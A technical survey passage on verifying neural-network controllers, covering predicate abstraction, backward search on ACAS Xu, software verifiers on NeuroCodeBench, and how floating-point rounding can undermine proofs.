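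Urban and Miné report that Microsoft has used this method successfully on Windows device drivers, but that the refinement sometimes never ends. For example, suppose a whole number x starts at 0, each round adds 2, and the only unsafe value is −1. The first condition is x = −1, so all other values form a single group. That group contains −3, from which one round leads to −1, so the analyser finds an unsafe path. This path is spurious, so the analyser adds the condition x = −3 to rule it out. But −5 leads to −3, so it then adds x = −5, and so on forever. With the condition x ≥ 0, the analyser would have proved the program safe immediately.

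If x can only take values from −100 to 100, the same loop ends after 49 refinements, when it has separated −99 from the rest. In general, the loop must end if the number of states is finite and each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group. This guarantee has little practical value for large systems, because the loop may have to separate nearly all the states before it ends.

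### Grouping states by predicates

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapts this kind of grouping to neural networks that choose actions. A *predicate* is a condition on the state variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same group if they satisfy exactly the same predicates. With k predicates there can be up to 2^k groups, but the method builds only those reachable from the starting states.

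To find out whether one group can follow another, the method asks a solver for a concrete example. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. One action is available when x ≥ y, and it lowers x by 1. Can this action lead from the group where x ≥ y to the group where x < y? The solver looks for values that satisfy

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1 and x′ < y,

where x′ is the new value of x. It finds x = y = 1, so the transition is possible under the rules of the system.

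The method then adds the network to the query, so the values must also satisfy the equations of every neuron, and the chosen action must get the highest output. In this example, x must equal y for the action to cross from one group to the other. If the network never chooses the action when x equals y, the solver finds no solution and the method removes the transition.

Each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the runs are, whereas bounded model checking needs one copy for every round. A general-purpose solver was still too slow, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. Marabou lets whole-number variables take any real value. If it finds no real solution, there is no whole-number solution. If it returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the method repeats the query for x ≤ 2 and for x ≥ 3.

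### State search and bounded model checking compared

The 2022 experiments also included an explicit state search, which took less than a second per network on the smallest Racetrack map with 1,000 random starting states. Predicate abstraction did not prove safety on that map until it had so many predicates that each state formed its own group. In a later study, the researchers dropped Racetrack because simple enumeration solves it easily.

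This supports the earlier estimate that state enumeration is fast on Racetrack, but the experiment had no disturbances. Vinzent and colleagues left them out because accelerations can fail anywhere in their version, so a crash is always possible if every acceleration fails. Christakis and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off their disturbance near obstacles.

The state search ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory every time on the other three kinds of task. In Blocksworld, a network restacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must keep certain tiles out of certain positions. In Transport, a truck must not be overloaded when it crosses a bridge.

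The experiments also included a first test of bounded model checking on Racetrack, using a simple implementation. Within about five minutes, it found crashes that occur three rounds after the start. When it went on to check longer runs, it reached only 12 rounds for the smallest network and seven for the largest within the 12-hour limit. A proof would require 50 rounds, though a better implementation might get further than this one did.

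### Finding the predicates automatically

In 2022 the researchers chose the predicates by hand, and their choice greatly affected the computing time. Too few predicates produce large groups, which make each network query hard, and too many produce a very large number of groups. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with the refinement loop.

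Their version checks a suspicious path in two stages. The first stage checks, without the network, whether the system's rules allow any run along the path. If they do, the second stage takes one such run and evaluates the network at each state to see whether the network selects the run's actions.

Suppose a vehicle is next to a wall with 3 units of fuel, and the network chooses to turn back. With 8 units, the network would choose to drive on, and the vehicle would crash. If the predicates do not mention fuel, both states belong to the same group and the analysis reports a crash. The method can then add the predicate "fuel is less than 8", which separates the two states. This is called *witness splitting* because the state with 8 units is the solver's witness that the network can choose to drive on. The network may change its decision at a different fuel level from the one in the new predicate.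 If it also drives on with 6 units, the method may have to split again.

The method also adds matching predicates for the earlier steps of the path. If the vehicle burns 1 unit per step, "less than 8" after a step corresponds to "less than 9" before it. The refined abstraction can therefore trace the distinction back to the start.

These are the times for networks with two hidden layers that ignore the cost of moves. The columns give the number of neurons in each hidden layer:

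| Task | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 9 s | 13 s | 1 min 22 s |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 4 min 15 s | 4 min 41 s | 1 h 39 min |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 8 h 6 min | over 12 h | over 12 h |
| 8-puzzle | 4 min 41 s (unsafe) | 11 h 4 min | 11 h 45 min |
| Transport | 1 s (unsafe) | 1 min 4 s (unsafe) | 1 s (unsafe) |

Networks trained to take the cost of moves into account were often harder to verify. With four blocks and 64 neurons, verification time rose from 82 seconds to almost seven hours. Across all 27 combinations of task and network, the method proved 14 safe and found real failures in six. The other seven exceeded the limits.

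For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker. nuXmv proved none of them safe, but it found failures in the same six cases and was sometimes much faster. Those failing runs were all at most four steps long, so the comparison is little evidence of how well either tool finds long ones.

### Easier networks and probabilities

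Only the solver queries involve the network, so the method can also work with other kinds of learned controller. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues used it for controllers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. These controllers were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than neural networks and performed about as well. The experiments also included a robot with real-valued state variables. It has infinitely many states, so the argument that refinement must end does not apply.

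Putrich and colleagues tested networks whose hidden neurons combine yes-or-no conditions with "and" or "or", and trained them to imitate ordinary networks in two ways. Networks trained to copy the chosen action usually performed as well as the originals, and the verifier finished on 12 of the 26 tasks, mostly by finding failures. With networks trained to copy the scores of all actions, the verifier finished on 16 tasks and proved safety on four. In one case, verification time fell from over six hours to 43 seconds. However, some of the networks trained on scores were much worse at their tasks. On one task, even the best score-trained network reached the goal 70 percentage points less often than the original.

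A plain refinement loop returns "unsafe" even if the failure is extremely unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure from the worst starting state. For one network with 64 neurons per layer and four blocks, the method took about two hours to bound this probability between 0.17 and 0.19.

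Refuting a claim such as "the probability of failure is at most 5%" takes more than one failing run. The method has to collect enough failing runs from the same starting state for their probabilities to add up to more than 5%. In eight of the 32 test cases, it collected more than 10,000 abstract paths. It finished 16 cases within 12 hours, but in ten of the other 16 it had shown only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1. General probabilistic model checkers did far worse, and only one of them solved a single case.

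### Searching backwards from collisions

Another approach works backwards from failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, began with all possible collisions and looked for the earlier states that could have led to them. A forward analysis has to follow every starting state, even though most never come near a collision.

They studied a much larger range of situations than Clavière and colleagues, whose forward analysis fixed both speeds and left 9.7% of its starting set unproved. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart. The controlled aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The two may also start at different altitudes, so the analysis involves all 45 ACAS Xu networks instead of five. As before, the intruder flies straight, and the sensors and turns are perfect.

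To avoid bounding the networks' outputs, Bak and Tran changed the controller slightly so that it rounds the state to a grid before calling a network. With a spacing of 500 feet, for example, every difference in position between 500 and 1,000 feet counts as 750. The network then gives the same command everywhere in a grid cell, and one ordinary network call finds that command. The aircraft's actual movement is not rounded.

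The search divides the collision states into small sets and processes each one as follows, leaving out the changes in altitude:

```
check(set S, command c):
    P = positions and speeds one second before S, under command c
    for each possible earlier command e:
        for each grid cell that overlaps P:
            if the network for e answers c in this cell:
                if the cell is beyond the starting distance:
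                    return "unsafe"
                if check(part of P in the cell, e) is "unsafe":
                    return "unsafe"
    return "safe"
```

As in the forward analysis, the earlier command selects the network. Under a fixed command, the movement over one second is a linear function of the positions and velocities, and the search can reverse it exactly. The search then discards every cell in which the network gives a different command. If nothing is left, no run of the rounded controller leads to that set of collisions. The real program saves work by keeping P whole when the network outputs c in every cell.

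A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets to check. The search usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same starting states, without rounding, and these runs also ended in collisions.

In one of them, the aircraft has already crossed the intruder's path and is flying away from it, but ACAS Xu turns it back into the path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the command changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction is the same, but the network receives a very different number. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

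Random simulation would have found some collisions, but not the ones the backward search found. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average of 17 runs in each batch of 1.5 million ended in a collision. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs. In the same-altitude simulations, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

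### What the backward search can settle

If the rounded controller has an unsafe run but the replay is safe, the search halves the grid spacings in turn and tries again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either proves the rounded controller safe or finds a failure of the original controller. Their main argument assumes that a failure is robust, meaning that all starting states in some small region lead to a collision through the same commands. For other failures, they rely on the limited precision of computer numbers, and the search could need an impractically fine grid.

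A proof for the rounded controller does not cover the original. It would apply to an aircraft only if the installed software included the rounding, which Bak and Tran suggest as a possible route to certification. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they obtained such a proof in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found that aircraft using the original networks could collide.

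The proof has another gap, because the search checks for collisions only once per second and can miss one between checks. Clavière and colleagues covered the whole second, and Bak and Tran say they could extend their own method in a similar way. This gap does not affect the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

Backward search is fast when its conditions hold. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, needed 227 processor hours at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran used the same speeds with the larger ACAS Xu networks and finished in 61 seconds, which is at most about two hours of processor time. The two proofs are not equivalent, because only Bak and Tran's requires rounding. Even so, a backward search using the speeds and starting distance of Clavière and colleagues might quickly show which of their unproved cells contain real collisions. The collisions Bak and Tran published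 don't show this, because the aircraft in them start much farther apart.

The search depends on there being few variables, because halving the spacing for all five rounded quantities multiplies the number of collision sets by 32. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes this kind of growth as a general weakness of discrete abstractions. The search also depends on movement that is easy to reverse. In a C program with many branches, the analyser would have to reverse every branch that could have led to the current state. The size and type of the network matter much less, since the search only runs it.

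### Choosing the next step

The methods also differ in what they can deliver:

| Method | Proof of safety | Concrete failing run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward abstract interpretation | yes | no | no |
| State enumeration | yes | yes | yes, if the model includes probabilities |
| Random simulation | no | yes | statistical estimate |
| Predicate abstraction with refinement | yes | yes | guaranteed bounds in the 2026 version |
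| Backward search over rounded states | for the rounded controller | yes, after a replay | no |

For an unproved Racetrack cell, the obvious next step is to enumerate its states. When there are too many to list, it makes sense to simulate before refining, since finding a failure in seconds can save a day of attempted proof. If neither a proof nor a failure is found, a monitor can watch the system while it runs and switch to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a Simplex architecture.

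## Can the network be analysed as ordinary code, and does a proof cover the deployed program?

Most of the methods described so far use a special analysis for the network. But a network running on a computer is also ordinary code, and tools such as onnx2c can convert a trained network into plain C. A general software verifier could then analyse the controller and the network as a single program, without the need to connect two analysers. It could also account for how the computer rounds numbers, which most network verifiers ignore.

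Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether existing tools can do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, each with a claim to prove or refute. The simplest programs contain one mathematical function, and the largest a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters. The team established the right answers in advance, for example by trying every possible 32-bit input to a function. Of the claims, 450 are true and 462 are false, so a tool that guessed would be right about half the time.

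The team ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP, a yearly software verification competition. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest.

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
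| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

### How the software verifiers failed

The two most successful tools, CBMC and ESBMC, are bounded model checkers. ESBMC made no mistakes, but it ran out of time on 539 programs and out of memory on 211. Other tools often stopped within seconds because they did not support a function in the program. 2LS stops at functions such as tanh or exp, and CPAChecker also rejects memset, a standard C function that fills a block of memory.

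Many of CBMC's false alarms have the same cause as the red maps that Christakis and colleagues got without a network analysis. CBMC assumes that most mathematical functions can return any number, or at best any number in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine, so it reports failures that the real functions could never cause. But it also reported failures in networks that call no mathematical functions, and these disappeared when Manino and colleagues replayed them.

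The team then added the source code of the missing functions from MUSL, an open-source C library. This cut CBMC's wrong verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct verdicts. However, 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer now returned "unknown" for all 912 programs.

PeSCo's ten mistakes are more serious than the false alarms because in each case it reported a proof of a false claim. All ten concern networks that encode logic formulas, similar to those in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 programs of this kind, none with more than eight variables. The best tools at VNN-COMP handled up to 100 variables, but the formulas were different and the problem was easier because network verifiers can ignore rounding.

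The programs closest to Racetrack contain control networks for tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. These networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Dedicated network verifiers had already decided all 296 claims about them, but of the eight general verifiers tested, CBMC decided only 80 and the other seven decided none. Each claim involves one network call, compared with up to 50 in Racetrack. Crab was not among the eight, but nothing in these results suggests that a general verifier could handle the whole Racetrack program today.

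### Eight years of one verifier

Manino and colleagues, who all help develop ESBMC, also tested its SV-COMP versions from 2018 to 2026. The number of correct verdicts rose from 110 in 2018 to 436 in 2023, but the 2023 version also declared 210 unsafe programs safe. A faulty implementation of *k-induction*, a method for extending bounded checks to runs of any length, had caused many false proofs, and nobody had noticed until the team released the first version of NeuroCodeBench.

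The 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts but also ten false proofs, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Counting only correct verdicts is therefore a poor way to compare verifiers. A tool that always answered "safe" would get 450 right, more than any of these versions.

Several other tools also improved sharply before SV-COMP 2024, after their developers had seen the first version of the benchmark. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 became part of the competition in 2026 and has had a smaller effect so far.

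### How rounding changes a function

Computers usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after almost every operation, so the network it runs differs slightly from the one in a mathematical proof.

SoftSign, an activation function, shows the difference. It computes x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it decreases between two inputs near 15:

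- For x = 15, the computer divides 15 by 16 and gets exactly 0.9375.
- For x ≈ 15.0000029, the denominator should be about 16.0000029. This is not a 32-bit number, because the gaps between neighbouring numbers double at 16. The computer rounds it up to about 16.0000038, and the quotient becomes 0.93749994.

The exact answer for the larger input is about 0.93750001. An error this small matters only if the program compares two nearly equal numbers, which can happen when it chooses the action with the highest score.

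The practical effect is usually small. Manino and colleagues converted networks from VNN-COMP to C and reran the known counterexamples for 208 false claims. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the claims.

### Breaking proofs about networks

An attacker can search for inputs where rounding errors make a proof fail. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that ignores rounding in the network. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its classification. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it, and added random noise of less than a millionth to the result. In 82 of 320 cases, the network, when run, gave a different classification from the one MIPVerify had guaranteed.

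The 320 cases covered five ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. The attack succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, against a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

Over-approximation gives some protection against rounding errors, because a loose bound often leaves room for them. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved none of the darkened handwritten digits robust, so it gave no false proofs for them. But this protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard could also get a false proof from CROWN by designing the network themselves.

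Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same weakness in a verifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. The verifier bounds how much a network's outputs can change when its input changes by a given amount. For normally trained networks, Murray found false proofs only for input changes of about a millionth or less, which are far too small to matter in practice.

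Murray then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two steps practically cancel, so the verifier's proofs stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such large numbers rounds away much of the precision the answer depends on. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but Murray refuted 24 of the verifier's 9,549 proofs. For a similar network that classifies photographs, Murray refuted 370 proofs, or 7.9%.

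### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy is *outward rounding*. Whenever the analyser computes an interval, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the SoftSign example, the denominator becomes an interval from about 16.0000019 to 16.0000038, and the quotient lies between 0.93749994 and 0.93750012. The quotient's interval contains both the exact answer and the one the computer gives.

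Each operation widens the intervals a little, so some proofs fail. How many fail depends on the number format. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards that belongs to the ERAN tool. In 32-bit mode it proved almost nothing on four of five image classifiers, because it had to allow for so much rounding. It lost no proofs to rounding in 64-bit mode. A controller with a small network may therefore be easier to verify if it computes in 64 bits.

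Murray's method keeps the exact analysis and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. On handwritten digits, the share of images it proved robust fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33.0%.

Outward rounding still does not always cover the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1 when computed from left to right. If the computer adds the 1 before it subtracts, the 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0. An analyser that follows the first order gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a computer using the other order would produce.

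Graphics cards run many additions in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or the precision and change their behaviour, and all the verifiers they tested missed this. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. Murray counts ERAN as sound for floating-point networks, but Murray's own proofs assume standard rounding after every operation.

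C code fixes the order of additions more firmly, although compiler options may allow sums to be rearranged. The C99 standard also leaves the accuracy of basic arithmetic to each implementation. A proof about the deployed program should therefore name the compiler settings and hardware it assumes.

### When is a counterexample real?

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it violated the task's conditions by no more than a small tolerance, which changed the claim being tested. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit 1.00005 as a counterexample. The organisers could have accepted both this counterexample and another tool's proof of the original claim.

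In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to meet the original conditions exactly. They ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the counterexamples by the output:

- If the output violated the claim exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had "proved" the claim received a penalty.
- If the output violated the claim only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof.

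The second rule protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of ONNX Runtime, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task can both earn full points. Because ONNX Runtime also rounds, a borderline counterexample could in principle cause a tool to lose points for a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because no fixed reference program can settle such cases for every computer.

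### Rounding errors in a loop

In a closed loop, even a tiny error can matter if it recurs in every control cycle. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only drive towards a wall or stand still. In each cycle of length T, the robot may choose any speed v ≥ 0 that does not take it past the wall, which means p − Tv ≥ 0, where p is its distance to the wall.

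This rule is safe in exact arithmetic. But if rounding turns a speed of 0 into a tiny positive one, the robot creeps forward in every cycle and eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot reverse. If it could reverse, the rule p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0 would be safe for errors of up to δ.

Teuber and colleagues first prove that the system stays safe for any error up to δ, then verify the network under the same assumption. Finally, they use the tool Daisy to generate an implementation with errors no larger than δ. The implementation uses *fixed-point* numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and need only integer arithmetic. When they applied this approach to an existing rule for adaptive cruise control, they found that the rule was unsafe under such errors and had to change it.

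Proofs that cover the deployed program are still unusual. According to *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems*, current reachability analyses of neural controllers assume exact arithmetic, although embedded systems often use fixed-point numbers.

### What the Racetrack proofs cover

The Racetrack program largely avoids this build-up of errors because Christakis and colleagues store the vehicle's state as integers. A rounding error in the network either changes the chosen acceleration or has no effect on the next round.

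What remains is the risk of a wrong choice when two scores are almost equal. If rounding can move each score by at most δ, the analyser can allow for this when it decides which accelerations are possible. With bounds lᵢ and uᵢ on the exact scores, it should keep acceleration i if

uᵢ + 2δ ≥ max lⱼ over all j ≠ i.

The extra 2δ covers the case where rounding raises one score and lowers the other. It could add a few accelerations and so turn some green cells red.

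The layer that converts integers to floating-point numbers needs similar care. For example, if it divides a coordinate of 7 by a map width of 12, the result has no exact binary form, so the network analysis must include the rounded value that the deployed network receives.

The proofs also don't cover the code that runs the network. The network analysis works from the trained constants, so it would not detect that the deployed code applied two layers in the wrong order. The proofs would also not detect errors in the translation from Clang's intermediate code to machine code. State enumeration can account for both kinds of error in the network call, because the search can run the compiled network on every reachable state.
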